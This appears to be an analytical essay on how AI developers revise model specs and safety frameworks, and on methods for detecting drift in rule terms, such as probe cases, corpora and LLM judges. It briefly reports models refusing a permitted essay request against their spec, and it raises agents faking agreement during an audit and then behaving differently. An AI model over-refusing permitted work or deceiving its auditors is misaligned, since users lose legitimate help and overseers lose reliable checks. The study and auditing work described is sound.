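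Seven months later OpenAI moved some way towards Anthropic's approach. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it announced that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It explained that models now need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style.

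The change may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, read a redline of the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The chain of command is still there, inside the section on human intent. His main complaint was that many of the examples have answers too obvious to teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a weakness in a document that relies on judgement, because hard examples show how to apply a value, much as decided cases show how to apply a statute.

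The objection to relying on judgement is that a model that fills the gaps in its rules also decides what they mean. OpenAI made a version of this argument in March, when it wrote that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the boundaries should lie, and the model would set them. Judges who read statutes by their purpose face the same complaint, but they publish their reasons and a higher court can overrule them. A model may interpret a rule thousands of times an hour, mostly in conversations that nobody but the user reads.

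Specific rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. Every version since February 2025 has required a model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, so even a detailed rule needs interpretation. The model should also generally refuse to argue about how higher-level rules apply to what it is doing. This protects it from users who try to talk it out of its limits, but it also prevents users from appealing to the model when they have a good case that it has misread a rule. Different models may also interpret the same rule differently, and researchers have begun to run experiments to test whether they do.

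OpenAI limits how far a model can rely on the purpose behind its rules. The model can use the company's goals, set out in the preamble, to help resolve an ambiguity, but it may not adopt them as its own. Lord Wilberforce put a similar limit on judges in the nurses' case. His colleagues outvoted him, which shows how easily people who accept such a limit can disagree about where it falls, and a model has to apply the limit without colleagues who can overrule it.

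OpenAI can overrule a model's reading of a rule afterwards by retraining the model. It writes that it treats a mismatch between its Model Spec and a model's behaviour as a serious bug, which it resolves by adjusting either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec will sometimes be right, because the model's behaviour will be the more sensible of the two, but whenever OpenAI does so it adopts the model's reading as the rule.

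## Can outsiders tell what changed when a developer revises its safety framework?

The usual way to fix an outdated term is to revise it, and AI developers revise their rules often. But each revision also replaces the text that outsiders use to check on a company. Suppose a company's policy last year required safety tests every six months, and the company has since changed "six" to "twelve" without telling anyone. If an auditor finds that the tests were ten months apart but has only the current policy, she will record full compliance.

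This matters most for safety frameworks, in which developers state which safeguards each dangerous capability triggers. Unlike a model spec, a safety framework sets out what the company itself will do. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. A typical clause requires the company to strengthen a model's protections against theft and misuse once the model could help people make biological weapons.

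### Counting silent revisions

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of this revision an outsider can follow. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its changes. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

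1. Find each statement in the older version that commits the company to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".
2. Look for its counterpart in the newer version, and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. List any new commitments as well.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.
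4. Read only the company's own account of the revision, and ask whether a reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

Zhu classified changes by how fully the developer's changelog disclosed them. Meta stated in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counted that change as announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. It mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog but not whether the discussions would become more or less frequent, so Zhu counted the change as partially announced. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In 2025 it kept only a clause that left third-party evaluation to its own discretion. Zhu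 counted this change as silent because OpenAI left it out of its twelve-item changelog.

The study reports two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / material changes

lenient rate = silent / material changes

Companies had published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The rate of silent changes is therefore 64% if partially announced changes count as silent (the strict rate) and 30% if they don't (the lenient rate).

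| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
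| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision and so has no rate. The headline figures therefore leave out the developer that explained least. If Zhu had counted xAI's 88 material changes as silent, the strict rate would have been about 71% and the lenient rate about 43%.

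A long explanation doesn't seem to help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long, yet two-thirds of the changes are undisclosed on the strict reading. Google DeepMind did best, with a six-item list of 358 words. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the version that list describes is the only one the company published without a press release.

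### Which changes go unannounced?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, which seems fair in most cases, the share falls to a little under half of all material changes.

On the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the company didn't mention it at all, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. On the strict reading, which also counts changes the company mentioned without making clear whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger, the figures were 70% and 52%. So when companies did mention a change, they were more likely to leave its direction unclear if it was a weakening.

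Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations for the gaps in changelogs. The first draws on Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger disaster, in which specialisation kept any one part of NASA from seeing how its small deviations added up. People who write a changelog would similarly record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. That would explain the gaps, but not why changelogs cover weakenings less well than other changes. The second is that organisations show outsiders rules that differ from what they do, and so say less about unfavourable changes. Zhu thinks this better explains why weakenings are covered less well, but makes no claim about intent, since the staff who write changelogs may simply be keen on whatever is new.

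The study has some serious weaknesses. Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding, other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks, and no human besides Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, though it drops to 49% when counted by section instead of by commitment.

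The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is also less certain than the percentages suggest. It appears in seven of the eight pairs, but some of those pairs contain only two or four strengthenings. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether AI developers are unusually quiet about changes. ISO also left a change out of its list of main changes when it stopped using the term "collaborative robot".

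### What a redline adds

Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu gives redlined revisions a silent rate of zero because every edit is visible. To test this, Zhu traced one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of 61 commitments, Anthropic had weakened four and added one, and the redline showed all five changes. On the strict reading, someone relying only on Anthropic's two written accounts would have missed two of the five.

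A redline shows which words changed, but not which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the policy. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) described the main changes in version 3.1 as clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance, whereas Zhu concluded that four changes weakened it. Readers can check both accounts against the redline, but they still have to judge which is right.

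Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0 of its safety framework, its largest revision. The company called this version a comprehensive rewrite, so a redline might have been nearly unreadable, and a list of changes would have been more useful. Zhu found that Anthropic had, without saying so, dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and moved its commitments on security audits to another document. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add that the company removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

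A version number doesn't always identify a single text. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a different text but kept the version number. It deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available. A contract that cited "version 1.1" could therefore have referred to either text, even though it appeared to cite a specific one.

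### "Substantially accelerating"

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a capability that could make every other danger arrive sooner. In version 2.0, a model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

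The removal of "2x" is the most obvious change but may not be the most important. It was only an example, and under Zhu's rules, removing an example is material only if it alters the rule. But without it, the company has more room to decide that an increase of, say, 80% is not substantial.

The other two edits clearly alter the rule. Without "can", a model that could accelerate research does not reach the threshold until someone has used it that way, so the threshold no longer provides advance warning. Replacing "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates" means the baseline will come to include years in which AI was already speeding up the work, so as progress gets faster, a higher rate would be needed to count as an acceleration.

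Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. Zhu counts the change as partially announced because a reader would learn that the definitions had changed but not that this one had become vaguer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) allows the company to use evidence of its own progress alongside tests of the model, and the company might argue that it measures its research closely enough to tell when AI is speeding it up. Outsiders don't have that evidence, but they could at least have compared a published estimate with the earlier "2x".

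### The pause that Anthropic gave up

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. By version 2.0, in 2024, it had softened this to a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place at once. Zhu found no sign of that change in the company's account. Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training in some circumstances until its security was good enough.

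Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
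- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and had not acted on safety as Anthropic had hoped.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models alone. A RAND report had called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. If it had, its promise to pause would have required very little, even though the wording of the promise stayed the same.

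Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the risks its models pose. The policy still commits the company to delays in two situations. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the model is safe.

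Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is true. Williams and Freund trace the warning to a footnote that Anthropic broadened in version 2, but they think the company let people believe that its commitment to pause was binding and did not correct them.

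Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They still prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also report the argument that if crossing any capability threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed it.

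In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive said that no incident had prompted the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the field should slow down, but still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule that requires it. Under the old policy, though, outsiders could ask whether the conditions for a pause had been met, whereas now the company mostly chooses when to slow down and for how long.

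### Stale term or looser duty?

Some revisions clearly respond to new model capabilities by giving developers more to do. Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023. Its risk reports must now cover some models that only its own staff use, including any that carry out large-scale research autonomously. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels, one of which concerns a model's stealth and awareness of its situation.

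In other cases a company loosened a duty soon after it became inconvenient. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it changed the policy so that its security no longer had to stop any sophisticated insider from stealing a model. Previously it had exempted only insiders working for a state. Anthropic published a redline and argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was the greater danger. That may be right, but no new AI capability had made the term "insider" outdated.

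Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mostly for reasons other than a change in what its terms meant. Only the first of its three reasons, the ambiguous thresholds, concerns a term that no longer fit what models could do. The behaviour of governments and competitors affects how much a developer would lose by pausing, not what "pause" means.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to classify.

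| Version | What a model or AI progress must reach |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (2025) | A lower level, where a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and a higher one, "dramatic acceleration" |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | One level, where a model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, but of overall AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
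| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not reached the lower level, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed that level, along with a duty to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks, although the new risk reports may cover some of the same ground. The old term may well have become too hard to apply, since "entry-level researcher" describes a person's job and a model can do some parts of it very well and others badly. But the change also freed Anthropic from a duty it might soon have had to meet.

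The "doubling" threshold is harder to reach than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so effective computing grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so effective computing would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Version 3.4 also clarifies that the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress continues at the same rate. But it measures the doubling against progress without significant help from AI, so the baseline doesn't move as it does with Google DeepMind's "historical rates".

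The threshold also determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when Anthropic must delay a model or submit a heavily redacted risk report for outside review. Each time the company rewrites the threshold, it also changes when those duties apply. Anthropic explained the new threshold at length in its July changelog but did not explain this effect, and a redline would not show it either.

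The timing of a revision alone can't show whether a developer fixed outdated wording or escaped an unwelcome duty. People discover that a threshold is badly worded only when a model comes close to it, which is also when the duty becomes burdensome. Dated drafts and test results would help by showing whether staff had complained about the wording before they knew how the model scored. Outsiders could also apply the old and new wording to the same models. If the old wording leads to a result that even its supporters consider absurd, it needed repair, but if the result is sensible and the developer would rather avoid it, the developer has loosened a duty. A developer that was only repairing a term should also be able to point to a new duty that serves the same purpose as the old one.

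### Reasons are not a list

Some developers already have to explain their revisions. According to Zhu, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. When they update a framework, they must include a changelog of how and why it changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

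A company can meet either duty with a general remark, such as that it made its safeguards less prescriptive. Zhu found no improvement after the California law took effect. The strict rate was 60% for three earlier revisions and 67% for five later ones, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

Zhu therefore proposes that developers be required to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so readers can check the list against the text. This would take little work, since the company's own staff made the changes. Zhu suggests that a redline would automatically meet this requirement, but a redline doesn't say whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment, so a list and a redline would work better together. Companies would still decide which changes were material and how to classify them, and the dispute over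 version 3.1 suggests that they would often consider a change a clarification when others think it weakens a promise. But a regulator could compare the list with the redline and ask about anything missing. The AI Office already receives the updates it would need to do this.

The duty to justify changes would also have to cover the right document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while a separate Frontier Compliance Framework deals with SB 53's statutory definition. California's duty therefore presumably applies to the second document, which has received less public attention. Its changelog records that Anthropic "revised" a threshold for chemical and biological weapons in June 2026. When Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, they were no longer on the company's portal, so a reader could not tell whether the threshold had gone up or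 down.

Anthropic keeps a better record of its non-binding safety goals than of its binding commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page still has the original wording of a goal that the company set in February 2026, completed on 6 October and removed from its current list on 19 October. A similar archive for binding commitments would let an auditor find their earlier wording.

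## How can a change in what a term covers be detected?

Archives and redlines help an auditor only when someone has edited the text. When the words stay the same, she has to look at how people apply them, how people use them in writing, and an organisation's records of how it follows the rule. The most direct method is to write a set of probe cases, fixed examples that she gives to readers today and again in a year or two. For the army's rule, one probe case might be "A person accepts a target from a list after reading the software's summary for five seconds". Readers would say whether an operator has approved the target, and the auditor would check whether their verdicts change.

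### Asking people

Legal scholars have already run experiments that amount to the first round of such a test. American judges often consult dictionaries or databases of text to find a word's ordinary meaning. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) tested whether these sources match what people think the word covers, using Hart's example, "vehicle". Some of the 206 participants said which of ten things were vehicles. Others saw only a dictionary definition or a sample of newspaper usage, in which Tobia had replaced "vehicle" with the invented word "ailac" so they couldn't rely on what they already knew.

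In a larger version of the experiment with 25 things, 96 US judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public gave very similar answers. All three groups split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle. Participants who used the dictionary definition ("a means of carrying or transporting something") sometimes accepted roller skates, which people generally don't count as vehicles. Those who used the newspaper sample mostly rejected aeroplanes and bicycles, and in the first experiment only half of them accepted a bus. On average, verdicts based on either source differed from ordinary judgment 20–35% of the time, rising to 80–100% for the hardest examples. Tobia then tested ten terms, including "weapon" and "labor", on 2,835 people and again found large differences.

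An auditor probably doesn't need legal experts to judge whether an everyday word covers something. But she needs a baseline, because people may have disagreed for centuries about whether a canoe is a vehicle without any change in the word's meaning. She also has to allow for careless answers, since about 5% of each group said that cars and buses were not vehicles.

The experiments were not designed to detect change, and researchers cannot ask people from 1919 the same questions. The experiments also tested the word "vehicle" outside any rule. Participants said whether Fuller's memorial truck, one of the 25 things, was a vehicle, but not whether a park should keep it out.

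### Searching old and new texts

Researchers in corpus linguistics search large collections of text to see how people use a word, and people in 1919 left plenty of writing to search. *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (Lee and Mouritsen, 2018) lists the words statistically most likely to appear near "vehicle" in three periods.

| Period | Some of the words near "vehicle" |
|---|---|
| 1910–1930 | motor, horse-drawn, wheeled, horses, steam |
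| 1950s | motor, horse-drawn, space, orbit, manned |
| 2010s | motor, electric, unmanned, aerial, autonomous |

The lists show which vehicles people write about, not everything they would accept as a vehicle. "Airplane" is missing from all three, and 91 of 100 recent uses of "vehicle" that Lee and Mouritsen picked at random referred to cars. Tobia uses the name "Nonappearance Fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that a word excludes whatever is missing from such data. Most of the people he asked counted an airplane as a vehicle.

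The adjectives people add to a term may be more useful for detecting drift. People tend to add one when the noun alone is no longer specific enough. Nobody had much reason to write "human driver" when every driver was human, so an increase in the use of that phrase would be an early sign that "driver" had stopped implying a person. An auditor could watch for "human operator" in the same way.

Old texts are often too sparse to show how a term was used. The historical collection that Lee and Mouritsen used has about 20 million words per decade, and only four words appeared near "vehicle" ten times or more between 1910 and 1930. A technical term from a weapons policy would be much rarer. Lawyers also forget to check the date of their sources. When the American judge Richard Posner had to decide what "harbor" meant in a law from 1917, he searched for modern uses of the word, and both sides had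 given him modern dictionary definitions.

Word embeddings can automate the comparison. A program assigns each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. A researcher can train one program on texts from the 1990s and another on texts from the 2020s, then compare which words have numbers closest to those of "operator" in each. If the closest words were "gunner" and "driver" in the 1990s but "software" and "company" in the 2020s, usage has probably changed. The programs need far more text than a single organisation's rules contain.

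Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, used a simpler method to study OpenAI's publications from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words and short phrases by year, and used one fixed embedding program to group the phrases by topic. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the company's web articles in 2017, 10 times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024. The early uses were mostly phrases such as "policy gradient", from a branch of machine learning in which a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. By 2024 the phrases included "usage policy" and "policy proposals". With only the word counts, it would look as if interest in policy had fallen and then recovered, when the later articles were in fact about something else.

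Mentions of "safety" in OpenAI's publications rose from 13 in 2016 to 687 in 2024, and the words used with it changed as well. Early phrases such as "concrete safety problem" came from research, while later ones such as "safety incident" and "safety security committee" came from running a company. These are raw counts, so part of the rise may be due to OpenAI publishing more.

The change in "policy" is also weaker evidence of drift than it looks. Both senses of the word existed all along, and OpenAI began to write more about governance. A reader in 2017 would have understood "usage policy". The risk of misunderstanding is greater when a rule uses the word alone, as in "staff must review every policy before release", because an engineer and a lawyer could read it differently and each think the meaning was obvious.

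### Language models as readers

Surveys are slow and expensive, but a language model can classify thousands of cases in a day. Researchers have used models this way to look for faults in the rules that AI developers write for their models.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the twelve models disagreed. Of more than 300,000 requests, over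 70,000 produced substantial disagreement.

The researchers then focused on five OpenAI models, because OpenAI had published a detailed spec. Three judge models read the whole spec and decided whether each answer complied. The judges found that all five answers broke the spec in 0.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed least, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves are probably flawed. In some scenarios, for example, helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the instruction to "assume best intentions".

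That inference is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. Some requests may be hard to answer well, and OpenAI may have trained the five models on different editions of its spec. Models can also disagree without any of them breaking a rule. For example, when a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer forms of protection. The judges accepted every answer.

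He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, studied how models judge compliance rather than how they behave. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and asked five models whether replies in real conversations complied with each one. They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. With five judges and a yes-or-no question, D is 0 if they are unanimous, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85%.

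Vague words probably don't explain all of this disagreement. Most conversations aren't about the future of humanity, so the judges also had to decide whether a reply about, say, a recipe could break such a rule. On the five rules that He and colleagues tested, the judges nearly always disagreed most when they had no instruction on how to read the rules. The instructions told them to read narrowly, broadly, or by one of ten other principles that courts use.

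The researchers also had a model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement among the judges. One originally required every reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version says a reply must not "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a reply about pancakes neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it arguably breaks the old rule but not the new one. The judges may agree more because the new rule requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts are not necessarily the ones the rule's author intended.

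### When the judge changes too

Both studies describe a single point in time. Researchers could easily repeat them, but by the time they do, developers will have replaced the models that acted as judges. If the verdicts differ, the researchers can't tell whether people have begun to read the rule differently or the new models apply it differently from the old ones.

AI judges disagree enough that replacing one with another can change a test's result. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each pair of the three judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. The three together had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of 5,000 answers, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic and OpenAI's o3 flagged 36%. An auditor who switched from o3 to Claude between two tests would have seen the number of flagged answers rise by about a third,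 although neither the rules nor the answers had changed.

A model may also give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) reports that three models gave unstable answers to 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of 500 questions. If each model's instability were independent of the others', all three would have been unstable on about 11.5 questions, and the actual number was only 24. Most of the instability therefore came from the particular model, so a model's unstable answers are weak evidence that a case is unclear. According to *Prompting from the bench* (2025), models' judgments about ordinary meaning also vary with the wording of the question and correlate poorly with people's. Newer models may well be more stable, but an auditor would have to check.

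One remedy is to keep the old judge model. Anyone can download the models that He and colleagues used, so an auditor could store one and run it years later beside its replacement. If the two give different verdicts on the same cases on the same day, the difference comes from the judges.

A stored model can't detect usage drift by itself, because it isn't updated as people begin to use a word differently. In 2030 it would still interpret "operator" as it did in 2025. It could therefore serve as a record of how the word was understood when the rule was written, but only if its interpretations matched those of human readers in 2025. To check this, the auditor should also test some people at the start.

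### Certificates that expire

When one AI agent instructs another, both need to apply the same words to the same things. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tells another to "flag high-risk cases". If one applies the term to any concern and the other only to severe ones, the second will miss threats while appearing to follow the policy. The paper proposes certifying each term for a limited time.

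1. Show both agents the same events and record whether each says the term applies, says it does not, or gives a neutral verdict.
2. Count the comparisons in which both gave a definite verdict (k), and those in which they contradicted each other (c).
3. Calculate an upper bound, u, on the true rate of contradiction.
4. Certify the term if u is below a chosen limit and the agents gave definite verdicts often enough. Use only certified terms for decisions that matter.
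5. Repeat the test on fresh events at regular intervals, and withdraw the certificate if the term fails.

The bound is a one-sided version of the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a true rate from a sample:

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

where p is c/k, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the agents never contradict each other, this reduces to z²/(k + z²). So even two agents in complete agreement need 52 comparisons to certify a term at a limit of 5%, and 268 at a limit of 1%. The bound is also slightly less strict than it appears. A term with a true contradiction rate of 5% would get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction about 7% of the time.

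In a simulation with two agents and six colour words, the researchers changed what one agent meant by a certified word. Contradictions on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, then fell back to about 2% after a new audit removed the affected term. The test also rejects good terms. When the agents had identical meanings and made only occasional random errors, an average of 3.8 of the six words passed.

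The researchers also tried the method on two copies of a small language model that they had trained to label online content differently. The terms "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6% when the copies used only those two terms. But "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed, and a content moderator could do very little without them.

The method tests single words, so "high" and "risk" might both pass even if the agents disagree about "high-risk". It also assumes that agents give honest verdicts. In early 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to be able to fake agreement throughout an audit and then behave differently, but that assumption could become outdated. If both agents drift in the same direction, they never contradict each other and the term stays certified.

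Sampling recent events can reveal changes that fixed probe cases miss. A set of cases from 1990 would contain no delivery drones, so an auditor could use it to detect that people had begun to read "vehicle" differently, but not that the word had come to cover new objects. A sample of recent events would include the drones. But when the auditor changes the events, she can't tell whether a different result comes from the events or from the readers. She needs both sets and should report their results separately.

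Developers of safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts with a scoring method) face a similar problem. When the thing a benchmark is supposed to measure changes and the benchmark does not, researchers call it "concept shift". The targets and vocabulary of hate speech change, for instance, so a fixed set of examples gradually misses more of it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers for *Between Rigor and Reality*, and only one regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an "expiration date" for each set of prompts he published. The others had not updated theirs and did not plan to, for reasons that included cost, a lack of new data and not knowing whether anyone used the benchmark. Five people, mostly from the researchers' own networks, can't represent the field, but Li and colleagues also found no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark.

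Two of their points apply directly to probe cases. Published prompts tend to end up in training data, so an auditor who uses models as readers should keep at least some cases secret. Benchmark developers also often set a minimum level of agreement between human raters and drop the borderline cases, which makes scoring easier but discards the cases where a change would probably appear first. Some of the developers regarded disagreement as a fault to remove, while others thought it reflected real differences between communities about what is safe. An auditor looking for drift can keep the disputed cases without deciding which view is right, because she mainly needs to know whether the amount of disagreement has changed.

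### Two hundred probe cases

Suppose the auditor writes 200 probe cases for "an operator must approve each target" and asks five readers to judge each one. If each reader answers carelessly 5% of the time, as some of Tobia's participants seem to have done, at least one of the five would dissent in about 23% of clear cases, but they would split three to two in only about 2%. She therefore counts a case as disputed only when the readers split three to two.

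In the first test, 10 of the 200 cases (5%) are disputed, and two years later 36 (18%) are. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 3–9% for the first test and 13–24% for the second. They don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase. The intervals are reliable only if the 200 cases are a fair sample of the situations in which people have to apply the rule, which depends on how well she chose them.

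The intervals are also calculated as if the two tests used different cases. She used the same 200 both times, so she can look at which cases changed. If only chance is at work, a case that changes is as likely to go from disputed to settled as from settled to disputed. McNemar's test, a test for paired data, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split between the two directions at least as uneven as the one she found.

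| Disputed cases | Newly disputed | Newly settled | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 36 | 26 | 0 | Below 0.001% |
| 10, then 36 | 36 | 10 | 0.02% |
| 10, then 18 | 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 10, then 18 | 18 | 10 | 18% |

For a rise from 10 to 36, the paired test confirms the result regardless of which cases changed. The paired test matters more when the rise is smaller. If the second test had found 18 disputed cases, its interval would be about 6–14%, which overlaps with the first. That rise would be good evidence of a change if all ten original disputes remained and eight new ones appeared, but it could easily be chance if 18 other disputes replaced all ten. The auditor can't tell from the totals which of these happened.

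She should also read the cases that became disputed or stopped being disputed. If ten disputes about AI agents replaced ten about guided missiles, neither the intervals nor the paired test would show a change. Even a clear increase in disputes might only mean that the second group of readers is more argumentative. To check, she could include some cases about a rule that technology has not affected, such as one requiring an officer to sign for each rifle. If disputes about rifles have risen as much as disputes about targets, the readers are the more likely cause.

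### When every reader agrees

Counting disputes does not reveal cases where readers agree on an interpretation that defeats the rule. For example, all five readers might say in both tests that pressing a key counts as approving a target, so the case would never be counted as disputed.

Zhang and colleagues found a possible example among OpenAI's models. A user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all five models refused. The researchers think this breached OpenAI's spec, which said no topic was off limits and models should present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. One could defend the refusals, because the spec's values also included factual accuracy. Either way, a search for disagreement between models would have missed the case because all five refused.

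Each probe case therefore requires asking both whether the rule's words cover it and whether covering it would serve the rule's purpose. Putting these questions to different readers would be sensible, because people who answer both may adjust one answer to fit the other. The results for the army's rule might look like this.

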